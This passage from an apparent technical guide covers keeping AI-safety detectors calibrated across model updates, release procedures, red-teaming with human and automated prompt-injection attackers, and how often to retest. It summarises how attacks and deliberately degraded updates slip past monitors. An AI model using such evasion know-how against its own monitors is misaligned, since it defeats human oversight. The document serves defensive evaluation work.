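AUROC depends only on which input in each pair scores higher, and adding the same number to both scores doesn't change that. The attack still scores higher in 38 of the 40 pairs. But the threshold stays at 10 while scores move across it. Moving the threshold to 13 if the scores rose by 3, or to 7 if they fell by 3, would restore the original results exactly.

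In Shire and Kim's 18 cases, AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. They compared their results with the criteria in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which counts a probe as badly degraded if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 and as unusable if it ends below 0.70. None of the 18 cases met either. They also tested every second layer of the models in their first phase, which gave 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and layer. A rule based on Duan's criteria flagged only 1.9% of the damaged combinations.

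Duan found that quantisation alone caused a large drop in AUROC in only 1.9% of tests, compared with 43% to 54% for several kinds of fine-tuning. This is good evidence that quantised models still rank harmful prompts above benign ones. It doesn't show that a threshold set before quantisation still gives the same false-positive rate, which Duan didn't measure.

Operators also cannot assume that a threshold will still work because the old and new models have similar activations. When Llama-3-8B was updated to Llama-3.1-8B, the false-positive rate tripled, even though a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations was at least 0.993 at every layer, where 1 is the maximum.

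### Fine-tuning, templates and hard benign inputs

An operator may also fine-tune the protected model itself. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on general instructions and, separately, on two collections of safety examples. After 25 training steps on the safety collection that didn't overlap with their test prompts, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moved benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They trained only once on each dataset, so the difference could partly be luck, but an operator who trains a model to be safer should not assume that its probe will keep working.

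The evidence on prompts and templates is weaker because no test changed them alone. Three updates changed the template or default system prompt together with the model, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in two of them. Hardware seems to matter little. When Shire and Kim moved one model to a different type of graphics processor, the activations changed slightly, but the false-positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value at any layer.

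An update can also raise false positives for one group of users by more than the overall rate shows. The XSTest collection includes 250 harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. After the Phi update, the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of these prompts as before, while the rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by a factor of only 1.2. For the Qwen update, the factors were 2.4 and 1.0. An operator should therefore keep a separate set of benign inputs that resemble harmful ones and test the detector on it after each update.

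### Checking and resetting the threshold

An operator can find most of this damage without labelling anything new if it has kept the benign prompts used to set the old threshold. Keeping only their scores is not enough, because the updated model has to process the prompts again.

The simplest check is to rescore the stored prompts and count how many reach the old threshold. If 10 of 1,000 reached it before the update and 40 do now, the false-positive rate has risen from about 1% to about 4%. Across the 156 combinations, Shire and Kim found that this check flagged 93.6% of the damaged ones and cleared 88.6% of the rest.

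They also tested an estimate based on the mean and spread of the stored prompts' scores. For a threshold T, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the operator calculates

z = (T − μ) / σ

and looks up the share of a normal distribution that lies above z. Suppose the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, and the threshold is 2.33. The estimated false-positive rate is 1.0%. After the update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.1, so z falls to 1.66 and the estimate rises to 4.8%. The check raises an alarm if the estimate has at least doubled or fallen to half or less, so it would do so here. If only the mean had changed, the estimate would have been 3.4%, which is why the spread matters too.

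This check flagged 91.8% of the damaged combinations (about 95 of 103) and cleared 89.8% of the others (about 48 of 53). These are point estimates without confidence intervals. On one update, of Qwen2.5-7B, the check caught only about a third of the damaged layers. A general test for any change in the scores caught 96.6% of the damage but cleared only 54.3% of the harmless changes.

Counting worked about as well as estimating, so an operator with plenty of stored prompts can just count. The estimate is more useful when few prompts reach the threshold. With a 0.1% budget and 1,000 stored prompts, the count depends on a single prompt, while the estimate uses the mean and spread of all 1,000. But the estimate relies on the scores following a normal distribution far into the tail, where that assumption is least safe.

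If the rate has moved, the operator sorts the new scores and sets a new threshold the same way as before. In all nine cases of the first phase, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single operator shouldn't expect such precision, because these are averages over 1,000 divisions of the data. By Berlin's rule, one set of 1,000 prompts still leaves an error of about 63% at a 1% target.

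Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, detection was 35.1% at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. In most of the other cases, detection stayed about the same or improved.

Resetting the threshold helps much less when the update has made the detector worse at separating attacks from benign inputs. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) illustrated this with artificial scores. A uniform shift in scores reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0% without changing AUROC, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal weakened, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. Varshney recommends telling the two apart by plotting new scores against old ones for the same prompts and fitting a line. A uniform shift moves the whole line up or down,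 while a weaker signal makes it flatter. The experiment shows that both failures can occur but does not measure how common they are.

Resetting the threshold from unlabelled live traffic would avoid storing prompts, but the result would depend on how common attacks are. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% before an update to 5% after it, a threshold kept at its old percentile of traffic scores was much too high. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

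### Protecting the stored prompts

Anyone who can tamper with the stored benign prompts can undo the repair and make the detector miss most attacks. To protect the set, the operator can restrict who may change it, log every change, and check it against a separately stored checksum before each use. Real users' prompts may also contain personal data, which is another reason to limit access.

A private set of labelled attacks is worth keeping alongside the benign prompts, because benign prompts can't directly reveal a fall in the detection rate. Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update can reduce detection of one category of harmful prompts without triggering either the AUROC check or the estimate from mean and spread. Labelled prompts from the targeted categories revealed the loss every time. However, Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack's results, and it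 covers only the categories in the set.

### Cisco's fixed score scale

Some operators have separate thresholds for logging, alerting and blocking, and a provider may have hundreds of customers who each chose their own. Berlin, who works at Cisco, proposes adjusting the scores instead of the thresholds, so that each threshold keeps the same false-positive rate. For each new version of the detector, the provider scores a large set of benign inputs, calculates what share reaches each raw score, and converts the raw scores to a fixed scale. The raw score that 0.1% of benign inputs reach becomes 0.5, and the one that 0.01% reach becomes 0.7.

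Between these points the scale is logarithmic, so a score of 0.6 means about 0.03%. A customer might log at 0.1, alert at 0.3 and block at 0.5, and keep those settings through every release. A score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of an attack. In the invented service, only 6.5% of the inputs flagged at the 0.1% setting are attacks.

Berlin's test on card transactions, mentioned earlier, used this conversion. A simple fraud detector produced the raw scores. Berlin built the scale from 59,706 legitimate transactions, then measured the false-positive rates on others.

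| Score on the fixed scale | Raw score | Target false-positive rate | Measured on other transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 0.30 | 0.0036 | 1% | 1.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.0207 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.9993 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

A customer would prefer the fixed scale because the raw scores are unevenly spaced. Going from 1% to 0.1% changes the raw score by less than 0.02, while going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes almost the entire remaining range.

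The measured rates are close to their targets, but the last one is based on only 13 transactions. Berlin also mentions that 24 legitimate transactions share the highest score. That would rule out any rate between zero and 0.04%, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. More importantly, the test used only one version of one detector, so it shows that the scale works on new data from the same source but doesn't show whether it would still work after a retrain. There is a good argument that it would, since each version gets its own conversion, but there is no measurement of this on prompts.

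The scale doesn't guarantee detection quality, so an operator still has to compare the detection rates of the old and new versions. A detector that assigned scores at random could also be scaled so that only 0.1% of benign inputs reach 0.5, but it would catch only 0.1% of attacks. Berlin's fraud detector caught 83% of fraud at that score.

The scale also depends on benign traffic staying similar. If the users change, 0.5 may no longer mean 0.1%, and the provider has to rebuild the conversion from recent inputs. Cisco acknowledges that the scale doesn't replace fresh benign data or monitoring, and that rules combining several detectors must be measured separately.

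### Release gates and silent running

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes how Cisco releases new detectors. A version cannot be changed once it exists. Each new version is deployed alongside the old one, and a central program routes each customer's requests to a particular version. Cisco can therefore return to the old version by redirecting requests, without rebuilding anything.

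Before release, Cisco runs the new version on a selected set of prompts, and specialists review where its decisions differ from the old version's. They can correct systematic errors with hand-written pattern rules, which are quicker to change than a model. The new version then runs in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without acting on it. If the results are acceptable, Cisco moves customers to it gradually. The process takes several days to several weeks.

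A release gate is a condition that a new version must meet before it goes further. Cisco's gates cover changes in the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, the detection rate and the share of inputs flagged. Swanda and colleagues don't publish the limits or how often a gate has stopped a bad release. They state that use by business customers has validated the platform, but give no figures. All of them work for Cisco, which benefits if customers believe that frequent updates are necessary and safe. The practices are sensible, and the code for the score scale is public, but the evidence for the platform is the company's own description.

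Silent running is safer than the logging-only trial of a first detector because the old detector keeps protecting the system in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05% refusal rate from such a silent month. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes the silent running of a program that checks an AI agent's output for faults rather than attacks. On the first day, one rule wrongly flagged star ratings that about ten sources repeated for legitimate reasons. In live use, the same false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the program then flagged nothing for 26 days. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show that the program would catch a real fault in production.

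Two detectors can flag the same number of requests but not the same requests, so comparing totals isn't enough. Suppose the invented service runs both detectors side by side at the 0.1% setting, and each flags 1,070 requests a day. If they agree on only 700, each also flags 370 that the other lets through, so the new detector would treat 740 requests differently. The two analysts could read all 740 in about four days. If they found 15 attacks among the requests that only the old detector flagged and 5 among those that only the new one flagged, the new detector would be catching ten fewer attacks a day. They wouldn't need to read the other requests to find this difference, because both detectors treat those the same way.

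If the protected model is changing and the detector is a probe, silent running takes more compute. The new model has to process a copy of each request to produce the activations the probe reads, even though the user gets the old model's answer. An operator can reduce the extra compute by copying only a random sample of requests.

### A release procedure

The steps below combine the checks that Shire and Kim measured with Cisco's release practice. The order of the steps is a matter of judgement, as are any numbers taken from the invented service.

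1. Save the detector, threshold, score conversion, protected model, template and system prompt as one numbered configuration. Keep the previous configuration ready to run, and if a provider hosts any part of it, get a commitment that the old version will stay available.
2. Verify that the stored prompts are unaltered. Score the ordinary benign prompts, the hard benign ones and the labelled attacks under both configurations, and count how many of each reach the old threshold.
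3. If the false-positive rate has moved, set a new threshold from the new benign scores. Check it on benign prompts that played no part in setting it.
4. Compare detection rates for each attack family, and stop the release if any of them falls by more than a limit agreed beforehand. A major update may also call for new attack tests.
5. Run the new configuration silently for at least a week, so that weekend users are included, and read the requests on which the two configurations disagree.
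6. Move a small share of traffic to the new configuration, then increase it in stages. With 1% of its traffic and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the invented service would expect about ten false alarms a day. Chance alone would usually keep the number between 4 and 17, so a doubling would probably show within a day or two.
7. Decide before the move which results will trigger a rollback and who may order it. Roll back the whole configuration, including the threshold. In the small example with 14 inputs, an operator who had raised the threshold from 10 to 13 and then restored only the old model would catch two attacks instead of four.

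## What should a fresh adversarial test measure?

The stored attacks in the release procedure test whether a new version still catches what the old one caught. They are a poor guide to attacks outside the collection, and they become less useful with age because developers train new detectors on published attacks while attackers move on to others. An operator therefore also needs fresh tests that use adaptive attacks on the current system.

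### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A high score on a public collection may only mean that the detector was trained on similar inputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three collections, BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo simulates office and banking tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, the author ran the tool calls that solve each task, with no attack and no language model, and kept the tools' outputs as benign inputs. He then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as attacked if it differed from the clean version.

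| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |

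The detection rates are for thresholds that flag 1% of each collection's benign inputs. An operator who chose the best detector on BIPIA would miss nearly every AgentDojo attack.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Excluding every attack string in BIPIA's training half from the test lowered detection only from 97.9% to 95.1%, so new strings from the same generator, in the same kinds of document, were only slightly harder to detect than familiar ones. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks used in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. The form of the input evidently mattered more than the wording of the attack. That explanation rests mainly on PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two detectors whose developers published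 enough training data to check.

False-positive rates were just as varied, from 0% to 78.5% on AgentDojo and from 0% to 93.1% on τ-bench. PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password update, and its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. However, detectors with many false positives on one simulation usually had many on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rank correlation for detection rates was only 0.28 between the two simulations and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. An operator can therefore learn something about false alarms from tests on another organisation's agent, but has to measure detection on its own inputs.

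All of these attacks were fixed in advance. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected fresh ones through a contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist injections, had followed fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier collections but followed 32% of those from the contest. Similarly, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector trained on jailbreaks from the start of a period became less accurate on later ones.

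### Tramèr's result on robust detection

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image and classifying it correctly are closely linked tasks. Developers of image classifiers had long assumed that detection was easier. Suppose a classifier with a detector attached either names the right class or rejects the image for every change up to a distance of 8, by some measure. Tramèr showed how to turn this system into a classifier that names the right class for every change up to a distance of 4, without rejecting any images.

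The new classifier passes the altered image to the old system and uses its answer if there is one. If the old system rejects the image, the new classifier searches all images within a distance of 4 for one that the old system accepts. At least one exists, because the unaltered original is that close and the old system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original. The old system never names a wrong class within that distance, so the answer is right.

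The search is far too large to run, but the argument can still be used to check published claims. If a detector works up to some distance, then a classifier exists that works up to half that distance, and researchers know much more about how good such classifiers are. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any then known. One claim implied 75% accuracy under changes where the best known classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing, the image-simplifying detector described at the start, was among the 12. Most developers had tested only fixed attacks, and adaptive attackers have since defeated many published detectors.

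An operator can apply the same check to an image detector by adding its false-positive rate, its missed-attack rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one detector in the survey, the reported rates were 20%, 19% and 5%. They total 44%, which implied at least 56% accuracy under attack. The best classifier known at half the distance reached 10%.

The result does not prove that robust detection is impossible. One of the twelve claims could be correct, which would mean its developers had made a breakthrough they didn't recognize. The comparison also assumes that unlimited computing power at the time of use would not make classifiers much more robust, which Tramèr considers likely but can't prove. His proof doesn't cover visible patches stuck on objects, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't behave like a distance. It also sets no limit for jailbreaks or planted instructions,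 which need not be close to any harmless text.

### Planning the test

The test should attack the whole deployed system, with the detector at its live threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can also let attacks through. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, written for developers of advanced models, allows tests of all safeguards together or of single components. Operators should run the combined test first, since it resembles what an attacker faces, and can then use component tests to locate a weakness. Testers can avoid real harm by attacking a separate copy of the system that holds invented customer data, but its configuration must match the live one.

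The plan has to state what the attackers know and how much effort they may spend. Abdelnabi and colleagues told contestants how each defence worked and gave feedback on every submission, but withheld the system prompt and the names of the tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition whose 464 participants knew more. They could read the conversation before planting an instruction in it, and knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take. Few real attackers would know this much, so the paper treats its success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. He, Wang and colleagues point out in *PIPETTE* (2026) that some researchers use "adaptive" for attackers who know the defence and others for attackers who keep revising their attempts. A test report should therefore state separately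 whether the attackers knew the defence and whether they could revise their attempts.

The test report should have a separate row for each attack family. On BIPIA, Sheltron caught 88% of one group of attacks and 16% of another at the same threshold. Instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to detect. No detector caught more than 39% of them except PIGuard, which was trained on such inputs. An operator may decide that this family matters little, but needs to see its results separately to make that decision.

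The test should include benign controls, some of them hard benign inputs, sent through the same channels as the attacks. If the detector flags 5% of the controls when its false-positive limit is 0.1%, someone has changed the threshold or the controls don't resemble normal traffic. If the threshold has changed, the test measured the detection rate at a setting the operator doesn't use. A few hundred controls can reveal an error this large, but checking a 0.1% rate precisely takes the much larger samples discussed earlier.

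The test should also count missed detections separately from harm. In the email contest, about 29,000 distinct prompts made the assistant call the tool correctly, but only about 3,000 did so without being detected. Attacks that the detectors caught triggered the tool much more often than those they missed, whereas in *Confidently Wrong* caught and missed attacks worked about equally well. The results likely differ because the contestants had to rewrite their attacks to evade the detectors, which often made the attacks less effective on the model.

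Suppose testers try 200 attacks, the detector misses 40, and six of those 40 cause harm. Of the 200 attacks, 20% were missed and 3% caused harm. If the next version of the protected model follows planted instructions more readily, the harm rate may rise to 10% while the miss rate stays the same. An operator who recorded only harm might wrongly blame the detector for the increase. To learn how many of the 160 caught attacks would have worked, testers can replay them in the test copy with blocking turned off.

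A fresh adversarial test should measure the effort needed for a first success, which is often more informative than whether anyone succeeded. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of request, the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. In the email contest, attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat a language model acting as judge as to beat text classifiers. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the success rate was 0.5% against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of beating the most resistant model and eight for the least resistant. If testers give up after 40 hours, they should record the effort as "more than 40 hours", because leaving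 such cases out would make the average effort look too low.

People who didn't build the detector should run the test or at least check it. The AI Security Institute recommends outside parties for either task. Builders tend to think of attacks they have already trained against. A detector can also do very well on its builders' own examples but hardly improve on other people's, as Shire and Kim found with hard benign prompts.

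### What fifty caught attacks can show

Suppose the testers try 50 attacks and the detector catches them all. If its true miss rate is q and the attacks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^50. That chance falls to 5% when q is 5.8%, so the test still allows a miss rate of up to 5.8%, with 95% confidence. For n attacks, the upper bound is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent attacks, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
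|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the detector misses none of 30 or more attacks, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same upper bound on the miss rate. A single miss widens the range considerably, so if the detector catches 49 of 50 attacks, the upper bound is 9.1%.

The 50 attacks might instead be ten rewordings each of five originals. If the detector always catches or misses all versions of an original together, the test amounts to five independent attacks, and the bound is 45%. The correct bound usually lies between the two figures. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the design effect introduced earlier makes the 50 attacks equivalent to about nine independent ones, for a bound of roughly 28%. The operator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, because every result is the same,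 so it has to use an earlier test or assume the worst case.

Revised attempts are even less independent, because a tester chooses each one after seeing the last result. In an adaptive test, it makes more sense to count testers than attempts. If 20 testers work separately for a day and all fail, the upper bound is 14%. This bound applies to the chance that another tester of similar skill would succeed with the same information and time.

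All these bounds assume that the attacks or testers are a random sample of those the system will face, which no operator can arrange. A detector that caught every attack in the test may still miss every attack from a new family. The bounds are still useful for rejecting excessive claims, because a test that can't rule out a 45% miss rate under ideal assumptions can't rule it out in practice.

### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

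Automated attackers make the duplicate problem much larger. A study by He and colleagues compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a language model to write prompt injections and reward it for each one that works. On the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model to resist each collection and attacked them in three new ways, two of which involved revising the attack up to about 250 times. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful new attack hijacked.

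| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good answers | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of good answers | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases, as Zorz (2026) reported in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. But two of the three differences are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the collections were almost the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks, so those rows hardly test whether a bigger collection helps. Zorz adds that the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The results give good reason to doubt that a larger collection makes a model stronger, but they don't establish that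 it makes a model weaker.

The evidence for repetition is more direct. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers, and grouped the descriptions into strategies. They measured how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two of nine intervals, although the tool kept finding working attacks. Both tools encourage variety in the text of attacks, so a reworded old attack can count as new. The researchers' own tool, which gets an extra reward for new strategies, reached about 0.60. The size of that advantage is uncertain because a language model did the grading and the tool had trained on a similar score.

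Operators should ask any supplier of automated tests how many different strategies its successful attacks used and how it counted them. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough. Dziemian and colleagues did only that, so their 8,648 successful attacks may include many rewordings. In the second phase of their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues blocked paraphrases of attacks from the first phase. They also recorded which team sent each attack, so an analyst can treat a team's submissions as related.

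### Experts, automated attackers and the public

Hired experts can focus on the harm an operator most wants to prevent. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours attacking agents, at a cost of about $20,000. Of the 2,894 strategies they submitted, 386 worked on at least one model, or nearly three successes an hour at about $52 each. Better-protected systems take longer to break. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team also uses programs that send thousands of prompts, so its results don't come from human work alone.

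Automated attackers can repeat the same test on every version, and the best now outperform people on set tasks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against models that were learning to resist it. The researchers tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and it succeeded in far more of them than the human participants had. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the people with one attempt and did much better when it could query the target first, so part of GPT-Red's advantage may come from the number of attempts. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

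GPT-Red also shows why a fresh test matters even when the scenarios stay the same. When OpenAI replayed the competition's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, the reported success rate was below 4%, so some of them may have worked. A different attacker might do better, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red.

Public competitions and bounties bring in people with ideas that the builders and their usual testers don't have. Dziemian and colleagues' competition offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted about 272,000 attempts in three weeks. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. However, a few skilled people accounted for much of the result, and participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. So a low number of findings may mean that a system is secure or that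 the best participants spent their time elsewhere.

Bounty programmes can test systems as customers use them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week programme for prompt injections against agents in production, co-sponsored by several AI developers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute warn that sorting and managing reports can take considerable work, and they advise developers to have sound basic security first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

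A small operator will probably benefit most from using an automated attacker for routine comparisons and having experts spend a few days on the scenarios that would do the most damage. A bounty makes sense once those tests rarely find anything and someone has time to answer the reports. This ordering is a judgement, since no study has compared all three on the same system with the same budget and time.

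### Retraining on the findings

A tester's successful attacks are valuable training examples because the detector got them wrong. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, outlines a loop for using them. Programs attack the live detector, the team verifies what got through, and the team then trains the next version on the verified misses and on legitimate prompts that the detector wrongly blocked. According to the abstract, checking machine-generated findings at volume is a problem in itself.

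Labels for these findings have to come from outside the detector, because a detector that has just scored an attack as harmless would also label it harmless in the training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* did reduce human labelling by periodically retraining a detector on its own labels, but this worked because jailbreaks changed slowly.

The operator must keep some findings out of training to tell whether the detector learned anything general. A random split would put rewordings of the same attack in both the training and test sets. PIGuard's small drop on the unseen half of BIPIA illustrates how little such a split reveals. The operator should put each attack strategy wholly in one set and reserve some attack families, and ideally one whole channel such as email, for testing only.

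OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked attacks by how often they succeeded, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each type of task and everything involving coding agents. The model resisted all of the replayed human attacks, but between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. A held-out set becomes less useful as developers use it to choose between versions, even if they never train on it. Findings from each new test can replace the oldest part of the set, which can then be used for training.

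Under the rule in the SecWest abstract, a new version ships only if detection holds and false positives stay within budget. The second condition is needed because training against attacks can make a system treat so much harmless input as an attack that it stops being useful. In He and colleagues' tests, one training method cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to about 16%.

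The two conditions have to apply at the same threshold. Suppose the false-alarm budget is 0.1% of benign inputs and the old version catches 170 of 200 held-out attacks. The retrained version catches 184 at the old threshold but flags 0.3% of benign inputs. When the operator raises the threshold to get back to 0.1%, the retrained version catches only 168, so the apparent gain of 14 attacks came entirely from allowing more false alarms.

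Whether detection has "held" at 168 depends on the attacks that only one version catches. Suppose the new version catches seven that the old one missed and misses nine that the old one caught. If the attacks are independent, the net loss of two has a standard error of about √(7 + 9) = 4. The true change could be anything from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of three. An operator that had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points could not yet conclude that detection has held, and would need to test more held-out attacks before release. It should also check whether the nine new misses belong to a single attack family, which the total would not show.

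## How often should the detector be tested again?

Test results become less reliable after testing ends because attackers find new methods, the provider retrains the model, and the operator's colleagues connect the assistant to new sources of data. The operator can repeat some tests every night at almost no cost, but a test by experts takes weeks, so each kind of test needs its own interval.

### Stored attacks, new attacks and automated attackers

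A regression run sends the stored attacks through the system again and counts how many the detector still flags. Most classifiers give the same input the same score every time, so if the detector caught 170 of 200 stored attacks yesterday and catches 168 today, someone has probably changed the detector, its threshold or the software around it. A run that uses every route into the live system will also expose a detector that somebody has switched off. A good result is enough to justify a minor release, but it is little evidence that the detector will catch newer attacks.

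CIS, a non-profit that publishes security controls, makes the same distinction in general IT security. Vulnerability testing only checks for known weaknesses, while penetration testing requires people to try to exploit the weaknesses they find. A new adversarial test is closer to penetration testing. It can justify relying on the detector for a limited time, against attackers no more skilled than the testers. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a penetration test shows how well a system resists attack within constraints such as time, resources and skills. The operator should therefore report those constraints with the result.

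In continuous automated attack testing, a program such as OpenAI's GPT-Red keeps generating new attacks against a test copy of the system. If no attack succeeds for a month, that is good evidence that the kinds of attack the program can generate don't work on the current version. The program may also have stopped producing new strategies, as PISmith largely did in the tests by He and colleagues.

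### How long a new attack stays unknown

Suppose the operator tests every T days and every test finds every attack that works. A new attack can appear at any point between two tests, so it stays unknown for T/2 days on average. If each test finds it only with probability d, an average of (1 − d)/d tests miss it first, and each of those adds T days:

average delay = T/2 + T(1 − d)/d.

For quarterly tests that find half of the new attacks, the delay is 45 + 90 = 135 days.

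| Interval | d = 20% | d = 50% | d = 80% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 135 days | 45 days | 23 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 405 days | 135 days | 68 days | 45 days |
| 180 days | 810 days | 270 days | 135 days | 90 days |

A weak monthly test, a moderate quarterly one and a strong half-yearly one all leave a new attack unknown for 135 days. For the operator with quarterly tests at 50%, raising d to 80% shortens this delay as much as testing twice as often. Once d exceeds two thirds, even a perfect test can't halve the delay, so halving it requires a shorter interval.

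The formula assumes that all new attacks are equally easy to find. If testers find half of them with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the average probability is still 0.5, but the delays are 55 and 855 days, for an average of 455. Attacks that the testers never think of stay unknown indefinitely, so it helps to change the testers or their methods between tests.

Automated attackers can make up for a low d by running often. A weekly run that finds a new attack with probability 5% leaves it undiscovered for about 137 days on average, nearly as long as the quarterly expert test does. Doing both cuts the delay to about 70 days if the two succeed independently. They probably won't be fully independent, since both will tend to find the easier attacks.

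Operators don't know d, but they can get a rough estimate by having two teams look for attacks separately. If the second team finds eight working attacks and the first team also found four of them, this suggests that d is about 50%. The estimate is probably too high, because both teams find the easy attacks first.

The costs can also suggest an interval. Let K be the cost of a test, N the number of new working attacks a year, and c the average daily loss from each one while it stays unknown. The yearly cost of tests and losses together is

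365K/T + NcT(1/d − 1/2),

which is lowest when

T = √(365K / (Nc(1/d − 1/2))).

Suppose a test costs $20,000, about what the expert attacks in *Render Before Reading* cost, and four new attacks a year each cost the operator $200 a day. With d at 50%, the cheapest interval is 78 days. It would be about 247 days if the loss were $20 a day, and 16 days if it were $5,000. The loss is a guess, but the interval doesn't need to be exact. Testing every 60, 78 or 90 days costs about $194,000, $187,000 or $189,000 a year in tests and losses. This calculation somewhat overstates the need for tests because it ignores attacks that the operator learns about in other ways, such as from a published paper.

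After testers find an attack, the detector also stays vulnerable until it is repaired. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of EU rules discussed below, includes the guideline that at least 20 business days, or about a month, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks from AI models. If retraining takes another month, an attack that testers find on the first day may keep working for two months. An operator in that position may gain more from faster repairs than from an extra test.

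### Events that bring a test forward

Some events make an earlier test result doubtful even if the next scheduled test isn't due. The table suggests a sensible first response to each, though the choice is a matter of judgement.

| Event | What may have changed | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the detector or the protected model | The scores, or how readily the model follows an attack that gets through | The release checks, then a fresh test if the update is major |
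| New tool or data source | The damage an attack can do, and the kind of text the detector scores | Fresh attacks through the new route |
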